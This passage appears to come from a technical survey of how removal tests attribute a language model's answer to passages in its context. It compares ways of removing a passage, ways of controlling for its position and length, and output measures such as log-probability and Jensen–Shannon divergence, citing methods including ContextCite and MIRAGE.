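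A tester can control for both position and length by using a neighbouring passage of the same length as the control. Suppose the prompt contains ten passages, and the tester deletes passage 5 in one run and passage 6 in another. The other eight passages end up in the same places both times, and the only difference is whether passage 6 or passage 5 fills the fifth place. This control needs no extra runs if the tester is already deleting every passage in turn.

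Controls are hard to choose. The tester has to judge them irrelevant from their content before seeing any scores. Choosing the lowest-scoring passages instead would inflate every adjusted score, because those passages may include the worst distractors. If every passage is on topic, there may be no suitable controls. The tester could insert an unrelated passage as a control, but this changes the prompt, so they would first have to check that the model still gives the same answer.

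### Averaging over orders and joining sentences

When no suitable neighbour exists, the tester can shuffle the passages. For each of $M$ random orders, the tester runs the model with and without $s_i$, keeping the other passages in the same order. The score is the average fall in the answer's log-probability over the $M$ orders. Each passage is equally likely to appear in any position, so none is systematically favoured by being last, next to the answer.

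A small position effect remains, because a shorter list has a larger share of its places at the ends. With ten passages, the answer is first or last in 20% of orders, and with nine passages in 22%. Deleting any passage other than the one with the answer has this effect, so the control for length removes it too. The main drawback is the extra computation, since eight orders of ten passages take 88 runs instead of 11. The random orders in a Shapley calculation don't serve the same purpose. They determine which passages are present at each step, but they don't change the order of those passages in the prompt used to calculate $g(S)$.

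Shuffling estimates how much the model relies on a passage in general, which may differ from how much it relied on the passage in the prompt it actually received. Shuffling can also remove information that the model learned to take from the order of the passages. Ma and colleagues prove that if the most misleading documents usually come first in training, as they do when a search engine's ranking sets the order, the best strategy is to trust early documents less. In their experiments, models trained on such data favoured documents near the end of the list.

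Training on shuffled documents can make a model less sensitive to position. When Ma and colleagues trained Vicuna this way, its accuracy no longer dipped for documents in the middle, although it then rose from 58.4% for the first document to 73.9% for the last. Retraining doesn't help a tester explain an answer the original model has already given.

Shuffling an article's sentences would break nearly all of its references. Testers can avoid broken references by treating a sentence and whatever it refers to as one source. In the example about John and Charlie, they would keep or delete the second and third sentences together, so no deletion would make it seem that John visited San Francisco. The score would no longer show which of the two sentences mattered, but separate scores would add little if neither sentence makes sense without the other. Software that detects which pronouns refer to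 which names could find many of these groups. It would miss looser links, such as "the second proposal" or "despite this", so a person should still read the highest-scoring deletions.

### Which controls researchers use

Attribution methods mostly omit these controls. Neither the leave-one-out formula that AttriBoT approximates nor ContextCite's fitting procedure has a term for prompt length or passage order. Cohen-Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the remaining text may refer to a deleted sentence, but their method deletes sentences regardless.

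Yuan and colleagues used the most thorough controls of the attribution studies described here, but they hid text instead of deleting it, so the remaining text kept its position. Besides the comparison with random text of equal area, they ran a second control because their search for copies hid more text than the marked evidence alone. Hiding random blocks covering the same extra area changed the share of answers that stayed correct by between −4.3 and +4.8 percentage points, while hiding the copies they found lowered it by around 40 points or more.

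Most of the other controls come from research on position and distraction. *Lost at the End* varies only the relevant passage's position, and Kukreja and colleagues use filler as long as the text it replaces. Lepori and colleagues use three random samples of extra sentences for each example, so that no single unusual sentence could explain the result. Attribution studies could likewise repeat a matched deletion with several control passages.

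## Deleting, blanking, replacing or hiding a passage

The grey boxes and placeholders that Yuan and colleagues used kept the rest of the document in place but added something the original didn't contain. Every removal operator changes something besides the passage's content. The table compares six operators on the three-passage version of the Harnfield question, where the tester wants to remove passage 2, which gives 1931 as the year the bridge opened.

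| Operator | What the model receives | What stays the same | New signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Passages 1 and 3, one after the other | Wording of the other passages | A shorter prompt and a new join |
| Placeholder | A note such as "passage removed" between passages 1 and 3 | Order and numbering | A statement that something is missing |
| Blank tokens | As many blank tokens as passage 2 had | Length and all positions | A long stretch of blanks |
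| Mean embedding | One vector repeated throughout passage 2's place | Length and all positions | A vector that matches no real word |
| Unrelated text | A passage of equal length on another subject | Length, positions and number of passages | New content |
| Blocked attention | All three passages, with passage 2 invisible to later tokens | Length and all positions | A jump in the position numbers |

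A language model converts each token into a vector, called an embedding, before its first layer. The mean-embedding operator replaces the embedding of every token in the passage with the average of those embeddings. This operator and blocked attention require access to the model's internals. The other operators only change the text of the prompt, so they also work through any service that returns the probability of a given response.

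### When the drop measures damage

Whether the tester deletes, blanks, replaces or hides the passage, the drop is the difference between the response's probability under an ordinary prompt and its probability under the altered one. The off-distribution objection to removal tests is that if the altered prompt is unlike anything in the training data, the model may give a lower probability to any sensible response, whatever the passage contained. The drop would then combine the effect of losing the passage with the effect of the unusual input, and a single run can't separate the two.

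*OmniTrace* (Yan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) hid parts of the input to models that take text, images, audio and video, and measured how far the log-probability of the original response fell per token. Replacing one random text passage with a mean embedding lowered it by 1.70, regardless of the passage, which leaves a token with 18% of its original probability on average. Replacing the passage with blank tokens lowered it by 0.03, which leaves 97%.

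Blanking the passage or image that Yan and colleagues' method ranked highest caused a drop of 0.31 per token in Qwen2.5-Omni, a 7-billion-parameter model. The drop with the mean embedding was more than five times as large. They concluded that it reflected harm done by the replacement rather than the passage's role, and they didn't use the mean embedding for text.

Subtracting the drop for a random passage, as in the controls for deletion, would solve the problem only if the effects of the damage and of losing the passage's information on the log-probability were additive, and they may not be. Deleting passage 2 of the Harnfield example takes the probability of "1931" from 0.90 to 0.02, and deleting passage 3 takes it to 0.85, so their scores differ by 3.75. If a mean embedding in either place lowered the log-probability by 1.70 through damage alone, replacing passage 3 would leave a probability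 of about 0.16. Replacing passage 2 probably could not take the probability far below 0.02, since the model gives "1931" a probability of 0.01 with no passages. The difference between the scores would shrink to about 2.1, and passages with smaller effects could become hard to tell apart.

Damage also depends on the kind of input. For audio, Yan and colleagues compared replacing parts of a clip with silence and with mean embeddings, and subtracted the drop from hiding the same number of random seconds. When they hid the top-ranked fifth of each clip, the remaining drop in Qwen2.5-Omni was 0.069 with silence and 0.078 with mean embeddings. In MiniCPM-o 4.5, the figures were 0.143 and 0.138. The choice of replacement also made little difference for video. Yan and colleagues didn't run this comparison on text passages, so their text result shows how much damage a mean embedding does but not whether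 using one would change the passages' ranking.

Blank tokens did little harm by comparison, but a loss of 0.03 in log-probability per token adds up to 3 over a 100-token response, which cuts the probability of the whole response to a twentieth. A rule that counted a passage as relevant whenever its removal halved that probability would accept almost any blanked passage. Some of the 0.03 was probably a real loss, because about 19% of the passages and images were evidence for the answer. The loss also varied between models. In MiniCPM-o 4.5, hiding one random passage or image lowered the log-probability by 0.08 per token, and hiding three lowered it by 0.22. A tester who uses blanks therefore still needs random passages as controls.

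### Telling the model that something is missing

A placeholder is easy to add and keeps the numbering of the other passages intact. Its weakness is that the model can read it.

Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025), in *AbsenceBench*, tested how well models notice an omission with and without a marker. They took poems, number sequences and code changes, removed about a tenth of the lines, gave the model both the original and the shortened version, and asked which lines were missing. They scored the answers by F1, which combines the share of named lines that were really missing with the share of missing lines that the model named. These are averages over the three kinds of text:

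| Model | No marker | Marker reading "missing line" | Ten underscores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 66.9 | 83.3 | 81.3 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 35.5 | 52.1 | 46.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 40.2 | 62.1 | 54.5 |

The same three models found inserted lines much more easily, with F1 scores near 99.5 on poems. Fu and colleagues suggest this is because a model can attend to the tokens of a marker or an inserted line, but a silent gap has no tokens to attend to.

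This result supports using deletion in removal tests. Models often missed a gap even with the original text beside it, so a gap is probably a weak signal when the model sees only the shortened text. Models also did worse when fewer lines were missing, and a leave-one-out test removes only one source. Models readily notice a marker, however. If the model is instructed to answer only from the passages, a note that one is missing might make it decline to answer, which would make the original answer less probable even if the other passages still supported it.

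The experiment doesn't show how large this effect is, because the models were asked to find gaps rather than answer questions from the remaining text. The models are also from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may notice unmarked gaps more often.

Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, compared deleting information with replacing it with a marker, in a setting closer to attribution. They had GPT-5-mini answer 15 survey questions in the role of 1,000 real respondents, each described by a list of 31 attributes, such as age, health and values. For each question, they withheld the three attributes that best predicted the model's answers, either by deleting the rows or by replacing the values with "Not Recorded".

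Suchecki and Florès then measured how much of the variation in the model's answers the remaining attributes could predict, as a share of what all 31 could predict when the model had the full list. This share was 53.7% with deletion and 51.1% with "Not Recorded". The difference of 2.6 percentage points had a 95% interval of 0.5 to 4.6, so it was probably real, but it was small next to the loss of 46 to 49 points under either method. Suchecki and Florès take the similar results as evidence that the lost information caused most of the change and the shorter prompt caused little of it. The small difference could come from the prompt's length or from the phrase "Not Recorded", and their design can't distinguish between these.

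The setting was favourable to both operators because each attribute is a separate row, so deleting one leaves no broken sentence or dangling pronoun. The figures are also averages over thousands of answers, and two operators can agree on average while giving quite different scores for the same attribute in a single answer.

### Putting other text in its place

Replacing a passage with text of the same length avoids both the gap and the marker. The prompt still contains the usual number of passages, all in ordinary prose, so the off-distribution objection mostly doesn't apply. But the new passage can affect the answer too. Kukreja and colleagues found that even a sentence unrelated to the question can lower the score of the correct word. The measured drop then includes the harm from the new text as well as the loss of the old.

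The choice of replacement also changes what the test measures. *CUE-R* (2026) tests retrieved evidence by deleting an item, replacing it, or adding a second copy. Its replacement is a passage on the same topic that doesn't support the answer. The framework treats deletion as a test of whether the evidence was necessary, and replacement as a test of robustness to misleading text. In the Harnfield example, a replacement passage about a bakery would test what happens without the date. A passage about another bridge that opened in 1934 would also test whether the model confuses the two bridges.

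One can reduce the influence of any single replacement by averaging over several. With $M$ replacement passages $u_1, \dots, u_M$, the score is

$$\log p(R \mid C, Q) - \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} \log p(R \mid C_{s_i \to u_m}, Q)$$

where $C_{s_i \to u_m}$ is the context with $u_m$ in the place of $s_i$. Averaging evens out the quirks of individual passages but leaves any harm that they all do.

In a retrieval system, the natural replacement for a passage is the next one in the search ranking. If the system normally supplies the top ten passages, the model would have received the eleventh had the tested passage not been in the collection. Swapping it in estimates the tested passage's effect on the whole system, but may understate how much the model relied on that passage, because the eleventh may contain the same fact.

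Replacing only the fact within a passage gives the model a false statement instead of taking a true one away. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Privacy-Utility Trade-off in LLM Interactions*, found that making up personal details did more harm than omitting them when a model had to carry out a task that depended on those details, but less harm in some conversational requests.

### Hiding the passage from attention

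Blocking attention leaves the text in the prompt but stops the model from using it. In each attention head, a token distributes a total weight of 1 over itself and the tokens before it. To hide a set of tokens $E$, the tester sets their weights to zero and rescales the others so that they again add up to 1:

$$p'_j = \frac{p_j}{1 - \sum_{e \in E} p_e} \quad \text{for } j \notin E$$

Suppose the last token before the answer gives 0.30 of its attention to passage 2, 0.10 to passage 3 and 0.60 to everything else. After the tester hides passage 2, the weights become 0, 0.14 and 0.86. Deletion causes the same rescaling, because deleted tokens can't receive weight.

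If no later token can attend to the passage in any layer, its content can't reach the answer. Lepori and colleagues say that blocking irrelevant sentences this way mimics their absence, except for the difference in positions. Blocking therefore removes the same content as deletion but keeps the prompt's length and order. It also leaves a jump in the position numbers, for example from 100 to 201, which ordinary text never contains. Whether this jump matters probably depends on how the model encodes position.

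Many tests block less than this, which can make a passage look unimportant when it wasn't. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) describes a version that takes less computation and scores the steps in a model's written reasoning. It stops only the token under study from attending to a step and leaves the rest of the computation unchanged. The paper describes this as an approximation, because removing the step would also have changed the vectors of later steps. In the Steven Wilson example, the sentence with the release date refers to the album only as "it". By the time the model answers, the tokens of that sentence may already carry the album's name from an earlier sentence. Hiding the earlier sentence from the answer alone would leave that information in place.

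The choice of layers matters for the same reason. Lepori and colleagues also blocked attention to the cue in questions such as the one about the bank, five layers at a time. Blocking it in the early layers lowered accuracy, but from about halfway through the model, blocking had no effect. A tester who blocked attention only in the later layers would have wrongly concluded that the model didn't need the cue. To match deletion, the tester has to block attention to the passage in every layer and for every later token.

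### When a shortened prompt is an ordinary prompt

The main reply to the off-distribution objection is that retrieval systems routinely receive different numbers of passages. A search may find ten relevant documents for one question and three for another, so deleting one whole document from a list of ten leaves an ordinary prompt with nine complete documents.

Experiments with whole paragraphs suggest that deleting text need not badly damage a prompt. *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence* (Li, Shi and Li, 2026) used questions from HotpotQA, where two of ten paragraphs support the answer, and MuSiQue, where two to four of twenty do. Giving only the supporting paragraphs raised the share of exactly correct answers for all six models compared. For Qwen3-8B on MuSiQue, the share rose from 35.0% to 47.0%. It rose to 39.5% when the model wrote its reasoning with all the paragraphs and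 received the shorter context only for its final answer. Accuracy should have fallen if deleting most of the paragraphs had badly damaged the prompt, but the benefit of removing distractions could hide a small amount of damage. Accuracy is also a coarser measure than the probability of a particular response.

The reply is weaker when few documents remain. A random test that keeps each document with probability one half will remove all of them in one run out of 32 if there are five documents, and in one run out of eight if there are three. The model is then told to answer from the documents below when there are none. Shapley values have the same problem because they need this empty context as their starting point.

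The effect of deleting a passage also depends on where the passage begins and ends. Splitting a document every 100 words, as Wang and colleagues did, can cut sentences in two. Deleting a passage may then join the start of one sentence to the end of another. Splitting only between sentences would avoid this with few drawbacks.

Removing many sentences at random makes the text less like ordinary text than removing one sentence does. In the 98-sentence Antarctica example, a typical random run leaves about 24 gaps, each one or more sentences long, while removing one sentence leaves at most one gap. Each remaining sentence is still grammatical, so this is milder than deleting words, but a retrieval system would not normally supply a text with 24 gaps. If the sources were whole documents, the same random test would create no gaps within any document.

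Single words are the hardest to remove because deleting one can break the grammar of its sentence. Deleting "opened" from the Harnfield passage would leave "The bridge to traffic in 1931", and a small fall in the probability of "1931" might then come from the broken grammar as much as from the missing word. *Dissecting Generation Modes for Abstractive Summarization Models via Ablation and Attribution* (2021) masked words instead of deleting them in one of its word-level tests, while its sentence-level tests always kept the input grammatical.

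### Whether the operators agree

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, tested directly whether the choice of operator changes the verdict on an explanation, though only for words. They kept the 20% of words that an explanation ranked highest and either deleted the rest or replaced them with words from other examples. They counted how often the kept words preserved the model's prediction better than random sets of the same size. When the explanation was based on attention scores, switching operators moved the result across their threshold for positive evidence in 5 of 28 comparisons. In the most extreme case, the explanation beat 86.4% of the random sets under deletion but only 42.6% under replacement.

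On long film reviews, though, replacement usually gave a higher figure than deletion, which Basu and Chakraborty think is because deleting most of a long text badly degrades it. Their replacement text isn't natural either. In one example, a film description becomes "gorgeous a seductive an". The disagreement shows that the choice between deletion and replacement affects results for individual words, but it doesn't show which method is right. The difference may be smaller for whole passages.

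None of the studies described here compares deletion, placeholders, blanks, unrelated text and blocked attention on the same text passages to check whether the ranking changes. Yan and colleagues come closest, but they rank only audio and video segments and test neither deletion nor blocked attention. Suchecki and Florès compare deletion against a marker on total predictable variation, not on the scores of individual attributes.

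This gap also affects comparisons between attribution methods. Yan and colleagues ran leave-one-out scoring and ContextCite with blank tokens, silence and black frames, then judged the scores by hiding the top-ranked sources in the same way. They treat both methods as a practical upper bound because the methods measure almost exactly what the test measures. A method that computes its scores by deletion could do worse on such a test simply because it removes sources differently.

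Until someone runs the full comparison, a tester can check individual results with a second operator. Basu and Chakraborty recommend reporting both results and treating the gap between them as a measure of uncertainty. Deletion and blocked attention make a useful pair for whole passages, because they remove the same information but only deletion changes the prompt's length and token positions. If both cause a large drop, a shorter prompt or a jump in position numbers is unlikely to explain it. With ten passages, repeating the whole test takes ten more runs, and checking only the three highest-scored passages takes three. The shorter check would miss any passage that scored too low because the first operator hid its effect.

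## What to measure in the output

Every removal test compares the model's output before and after the removal. Most of the tests described so far compare the log-probability of the original response. Researchers also use other quantities, and the choice can change which passage looks most important. In the table, $C'$ is the context without the tested passage, and $r_{<i}$ is the part of the response before token $i$. $P_i$ and $P'_i$ are the probabilities the model gives every possible token at position $i$, with the full and the shortened context. Acc is the share of newly generated answers that are correct.

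| Quantity | Change after the removal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of the response | $\log p(R \mid C, Q) - \log p(R \mid C', Q)$ | Which part of the response changed |
| Logit of the response | $\log \frac{p(R \mid C, Q)}{1 - p(R \mid C, Q)} - \log \frac{p(R \mid C', Q)}{1 - p(R \mid C', Q)}$ | Which part of the response changed |
| Log-probability of one statement | $\log p(r_i, \dots, r_j \mid C, Q, r_{<i}) - \log p(r_i, \dots, r_j \mid C', Q, r_{<i})$ | Influence that arrives through earlier text |
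| Log-probability of one token | $\log p(r_i \mid C, Q, r_{<i}) - \log p(r_i \mid C', Q, r_{<i})$ | Facts that span several tokens, and influence through earlier text |
| Divergence between distributions | $D(P_i, P'_i)$ | Whether the original token became more or less probable |
| Correctness of new answers | $\text{Acc}(C) - \text{Acc}(C')$ | Changes that leave right answers right or wrong answers wrong |

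### One changed word in a long answer

Suppose the model answers the Harnfield question in a sentence of twelve tokens, one of which is the year. Removing passage 2 lowers the probability of the year from 0.95 to 0.05 and leaves the probabilities of the other eleven tokens unchanged. The log-probability of the sentence falls by ln(0.95/0.05), or 2.94 nats. This averages 0.25 nats per token, the same as if every token had kept 78% of its probability. A tester who looked only for large average falls would dismiss passage 2, the only passage that contains the date.

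Averaging doesn't change how the passages rank, so a total and an average can both put the wrong passage first. If removing another passage made the sentence's phrasing slightly less natural and lowered every token's score by 0.30, that passage would have a total of 3.60 and an average of 0.30, both higher than for the passage with the date. Ranking by the largest fall on any one token would put the passage with the date first, at 2.94 against 0.30.

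Totals are a bigger problem for longer answers, because small losses per token add up. Cohen-Wang and colleagues limit this problem in their experiments by scoring each sentence of the response separately. The total for the sentence with the date then includes only that sentence's twelve tokens, though a small change to all twelve can still outweigh a large change to one.

Scoring only the year avoids the dilution, but the tester has to choose which token to score. A name or number may also consist of several tokens. If the tokeniser splits "Amos" into "Am" and "os", the model will almost always continue "Am" with "os", whether or not the passage is there. Nearly all of the fall is then on the first token, and a tester who scored only the second would find almost no effect. Adding up the falls over the whole name avoids this problem.

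This narrowing matters most for long reports. In *FACTUM*, Dassen, Kotula and colleagues (2026) had two Llama models write reports from up to 15 documents and examined each citation at a single token, the digit that identifies the source. The reports averaged about 782 tokens for the 3-billion-parameter model and 1,091 for the 8-billion-parameter one. A fall of 2.94 on one digit would be about 0.003 when averaged over 1,091 tokens.

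Dassen and colleagues measured activity inside the model at the citation digit, without removing any documents, and trained a classifier to separate correct citations from wrong ones. A larger model had labelled the citations by checking whether the cited document backed the sentence, so the test doesn't show whether the document caused the citation. The researchers warn of "attribution drift", in which a model loses track of its sources as its text grows, but their counts don't settle whether this happens. Of the two models compared, the larger wrote longer reports, yet 19% of its citations were wrong, against 31% for the smaller, and the difference in size could hide an effect of length. A removal test on the same digit would have to keep the original document numbers, since renumbering alone could change the digit.

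### Comparing whole distributions

The probability of the original token is one number out of the thousands that the model computes at each position. A divergence compares all of them. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is

$$\text{KL}(P \,\|\, P') = \sum_{t} P(t) \log \frac{P(t)}{P'(t)}$$

where the sum runs over every token $t$ in the vocabulary. It becomes infinite if the shortened context gives zero probability to a token that was possible before. The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) avoids this by comparing each distribution with their average, $M = \frac{1}{2}(P + P')$:

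$$\text{JSD}(P, P') = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}(P \,\|\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}(P' \,\|\, M)$$

With base-2 logarithms it lies between 0 and 1 bit. The table applies the measures to a single token of the response, assuming that one other token has all the remaining probability.

| What the removal does to the original token | Fall in log-probability (nats) | Fall in logit | KL (bits) | JSD (bits) |
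|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowers it from 0.90 to 0.02 | 3.81 | 6.09 | 4.61 | 0.69 |
| Lowers it from 0.90 to 0.0002 | 8.41 | 10.71 | 10.59 | 0.76 |
| Leaves it at 0.50 but changes the rival | 0 | 0 | infinite | 0.50 |
| Raises it from 0.50 to 0.90 | −0.59 | −2.20 | 0.74 | 0.15 |
| Lowers it from 0.999 to 0.99 | 0.01 | 2.31 | 0.01 | 0.003 |

JSD barely distinguishes a very unlikely token from a nearly impossible one, which is useful if the tester cares only whether the model still gives the same answer. It also has no sign, so a distracting passage whose removal makes the answer more probable gets a positive score, just as a supporting passage does. In the third row, the divergence is positive although the answer's log-probability did not change, because the removal affected only the probabilities of other tokens. Whether that counts as influence depends on what the test is meant to find out.

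Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Attributing Response to Context*, built a method called ARC-JSD on this measure. It removes one sentence at a time, computes the divergence at each token of the original response and adds up the results:

$$\text{JSD}(s) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{JSD}(P_i, P'_i)$$

In one example, a small Qwen model answered a question about mosquitoes with "A mosquito has two wings." The highest-scoring context sentence mentions "a pair of wings", and "two" had the largest divergence in the response. Another answer named Amos and Wilfrid Ayre as the founders of a shipbuilding company, and the divergence was concentrated on pieces of their names, such as "Am" and "Wil".

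Li and colleagues compared ARC-JSD with three other methods, including ContextCite, on how often the top-ranked sentence was one that annotators had marked as evidence. ARC-JSD improved accuracy by about 10.7% on average. This test measures agreement with annotators about which sentences support the answer. It doesn't isolate the benefit of the divergence, because ContextCite removes sentences at random instead of one at a time, and that difference may explain part of the gain. Ordinary leave-one-out scores would be the fairest comparison because they need the same runs, but they aren't among the three baselines. Li and colleagues did test JSD against KL and three other distances between distributions, and JSD gave the best accuracy for the compute it used.

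Their proposed warning for unsupported answers is less convincing. If every sentence scores below 0.02 bits, they would label the answer "low-evidence" and report that the model used no passage. But the score is a sum over tokens, so a 100-token answer reaches 0.02 bits with an average of 0.0002 per token. A threshold that suits a short answer like "A mosquito has two wings." won't suit a paragraph. Two passages that state the same fact could also both fall below the threshold, even if the model relied on that fact.

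### Finding the tokens that the context changed

A tester can also use the comparison to choose which tokens to measure. Sarti, Chrupała and colleagues introduced a method for this, called PECoRe, in *Quantifying the Plausibility of Context Reliance in Neural Machine Translation* (2023). It first finds the words in a translation that depend on earlier sentences, then traces each of them back to particular words in those sentences.

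French has two words for "they", "ils" and "elles", and an earlier sentence may be the only clue to which is right. In one example, a translation model writes "Sont-elles à l'hôtel?" when it has the earlier text but would write "Ils sont à l'hôtel?" without it. The word order differs as well as the pronoun, so comparing the two translations word by word would be awkward. PECoRe instead keeps the translation written with the earlier text and calculates the probability of each of its tokens with and without that text.

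Sarti and colleagues tested several ways to compare the two runs. If a token has probability $p$ with the earlier text and $p'$ without it, one measure is $p/(p + p')$ and another is $-\log(p/p')$. The second is the leave-one-out score with its sign reversed, treating the whole context as a single source. They also tried the KL divergence. The method marks a token as context-dependent if its score is at least one standard deviation above the average for the translation. On 650 translations with human annotations, KL did as well as or better than the other two measures, which suggests that the probabilities of tokens the model didn't choose contain useful information.

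Because the method doesn't need annotations, it can find dependence that nobody was looking for. One model translated a "26-00 win" as a win of "26:00", and PECoRe traced the colon to a kick-off time of "10:00" in the previous sentence. A tester choosing tokens in advance would probably not have chosen the colon. All of these experiments were on machine translation.

Qi, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *Model Internals-based Answer Attribution for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, adapted the method to retrieved documents and called it MIRAGE. It works as follows:

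1. Run the model on the original answer with all the documents and with none, and compute the KL divergence at each token.
2. Flag the tokens whose divergence is at least one standard deviation above the answer's average.
3. For each flagged token, find the token that the model would have written there without the documents.
4. Compute how sensitive the difference between the two tokens' probabilities is to each word of the documents, using gradients.
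5. Cite the documents that contain the most influential words, such as the top 5%.

MIRAGE's first step removes every document at once, so no copies of a fact remain in other documents, as they can when a tester removes one passage at a time. This step takes two passes through the model. The gradient step adds a backward pass for each flagged token and requires access to the model's weights. MIRAGE uses gradients instead of removal to choose between documents, so it never tests whether the answer would stay the same without the document it cites.

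The threshold depends on the other tokens in the answer, which causes problems for short answers. Suppose eleven tokens have a divergence of 0.05 and the year has 3.2. The threshold is 1.18, and only the year exceeds it. But if an answer has three tokens with a divergence of 3.0 and one with 0.1, the threshold is 3.53, so the rule flags nothing even though nearly the whole answer depends on the documents. The rule always flags a one-token answer, because the standard deviation is zero and the threshold equals that token's score. Qi and colleagues found that citation quality was lower for short sentences. They suggest that their evaluation may be partly responsible, since it gives uncited sentences a score of zero.

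On questions in five languages, MIRAGE agreed with human judgments of which documents supported an answer 83.4% of the time, or 86.7% with a threshold tuned on 142 annotated examples. A large model trained to check whether one text implies another reached 84.2% with the help of machine translation. On longer answers, Qi and colleagues used the same kind of checking model to compare MIRAGE's citations with those that two 7-billion-parameter models wrote themselves. MIRAGE's citations had an F1 score of 45.6, compared with 30.6 for Zephyr's own, but only 27.6, compared with 26.0, for Llama 2.

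These tests measure whether a document supports a claim, which can mislead when the model got the claim by misreading the document. In one of the disagreements, Zephyr wrote that a person can prevent false alarms by entering a code on the keypad, and the third document explained how to stop a siren that has already gone off. MIRAGE cited nothing, which Qi and colleagues count as correct because the document doesn't support the claim. But the claim looks like a misreading of that document. If it was, a contributive method should have cited the document. Removing the document would have been a direct way to test whether the claim depended on it.

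### Influence that passes through earlier text

All the measures that keep the original response can miss a dependence on the context when an earlier part of the response repeats the relevant information. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example of a response that begins "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." A source in the context gives the year of birth. When the tester removes that source and scores the second sentence, the model can still work out the age from the first, so the second sentence appears not to depend on the context.

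Writing $S_1$ for the first sentence and $S_2$ for the second, the probability that matters for the full effect of the removal is

$$p(S_2 \mid C', Q) = \sum_{S_1} p(S_1 \mid C', Q)\; p(S_2 \mid C', Q, S_1)$$

where the sum covers every first sentence that the model might have written. Suppose the model writes "1990" with probability 0.98 if it has the source and 0.04 if it doesn't, and then writes "34" with probability 0.95 in either case. If no other year leads to "34", the probability of "34" falls from 0.93 to 0.04, a loss of 3.20 nats. The statement-level score is zero because it fixes $S_1$ and compares 0.95 with 0.95.

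The same thing happens on a larger scale in models that write out their reasoning before answering. According to *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, the final response is often a highly condensed version of this reasoning. If the tester removes a passage but keeps the reasoning the model wrote after reading it, the passage may score near zero. The paper's method attributes the response to the reasoning, which explains the last step but not where the reasoning came from.

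Scoring both sentences together would include the loss on "1990", but wouldn't show that the age depends on it. Tracing the dependence backwards is more informative, first from "34" to "1990" by removing the earlier sentence from the response, then from "1990" to the source. *Tokengeist* does this for conversations, following each turn back to the turns it drew on. Its benchmark has 3,970 passages to explain from 685 conversations, with chains of up to 17 steps. Across four models, the step-by-step method recovered 82% to 94% of the sources, while ordinary methods that scored the whole transcript at once recovered 11% to 38%.

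Other methods compute all the chains together. They tabulate how strongly each token influences each later one, multiply the influences along every path from a source to the answer, and add the products. For example, if the source's influence on the first sentence is 0.9, the first sentence's influence on the second is 0.8, and the source's direct influence on the second is 0.02, then the source's total influence on the second sentence is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.02 = 0.74. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) describes such a method for text, and *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) describes one for models that also take images.

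Multiplying the influences along an indirect path makes sense if each is something like a share, but not if each is a change in log-probability, because the product of two 3-nat falls has no clear meaning. The total can also differ from the effect of actually removing the source if the steps interact. Generating a new answer without the source automatically includes every indirect path.

### When the tester can only read new answers

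Some companies don't give outside users the probabilities that these measures need. According to *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution* (2025), neither Google's Gemini nor Anthropic's Claude provided log-probabilities at the time. Pan and colleagues ran their bandit method on commercial services that did provide them. They ran ContextCite on their own machine because, they say, it needs the model's full logits, although its formula uses only the probability of the response.

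Some services report probabilities only for the tokens they generate, so the tester can't score the original response directly. If the service also lists other likely tokens, the tester can ask for the year alone and read its probability from that list. If "1931" is no longer on the list after a removal, the tester knows only that it is less probable than the last token listed.

With no probabilities at all, the tester can estimate them by sampling. If $m$ runs on the same prompt produce the next tokens $\hat{Y}^{(1)}, \dots, \hat{Y}^{(m)}$, the estimate for a token $y$ is the share of runs that produced it:

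$$\hat{p}(y) = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{j=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}\{\hat{Y}^{(j)} = y\}$$

To score a whole response this way, the tester has to repeat the sampling at every token, and the service has to accept the beginning of a response as input. Rare tokens are also a problem. If removing passage 2 lowers the probability of "1931" to 0.02, the token has a 67% chance of not appearing in any of 20 runs. The estimate is then zero, its logarithm is minus infinity, and the log-probability score is useless.

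Large effects are still easy to see. With 20 runs each, a tester would expect about 18 correct answers from the full Harnfield context and almost none without passage 2. Small effects take far more runs. The standard error of a difference between two estimated probabilities is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1 - p)}{m} + \frac{p'(1 - p')}{m}}$$

If an answer has a probability of 0.90 with the full context and 0.80 with a passage removed, estimating each probability from 20 runs gives the difference a standard error of 0.11, which is larger than the difference itself. With 100 runs each, the difference is two standard errors. Testing ten passages at that precision takes 1,100 answers, 100 with the full context and 100 with each passage removed. When the model's probabilities are available, the same test takes 11 forward passes.

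Always taking the most probable token removes the randomness, but the answer is still unstable. A fall in that token's probability from 0.51 to 0.49 can change the answer, while a fall from 0.99 to 0.60 does not. Changing one early word can also alter everything after it.

Longer answers raise the problem of paraphrase, because two answers may say the same thing in different words. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (2024) lists several ways to turn a comparison between two texts into a score:

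- The cosine similarity between embeddings, which are vectors that represent the texts' meanings
- The log-probability that a separate model, BART, gives to the original answer when its input is the new one
- The log-odds that the original answer implies the new one, according to a model trained to judge implication

Embedding similarity can hide a factual difference. "The bridge opened in 1931" may well be closer to "The bridge opened in 1928" than to "Traffic first crossed it in 1931", although only the latter gives the same date. An implication check is better suited to this, but its direction matters. An answer that gives the year and the builder's name implies one that gives only the year, but not the reverse. If removing context makes the model leave out the builder's name, checking only whether the original answer implies the new one would miss the change. For a short factual answer,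 extracting the year and comparing it exactly is simpler and more reliable than any of these.

The choice of similarity measure can also bias a comparison between methods. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) describes a version of LIME that sends shortened prompts to a closed model and scores each new answer against the original sentence. It computes these scores with BERTScore, which matches each token in one text with the most similar token in the other. The paper's later evaluation uses the cosine similarity of embeddings, so scoring with that measure would have given this version of LIME an unfair advantage. Pan and colleagues also use BERTScore, and they count a lower similarity after removal as evidence that the removed segments mattered.

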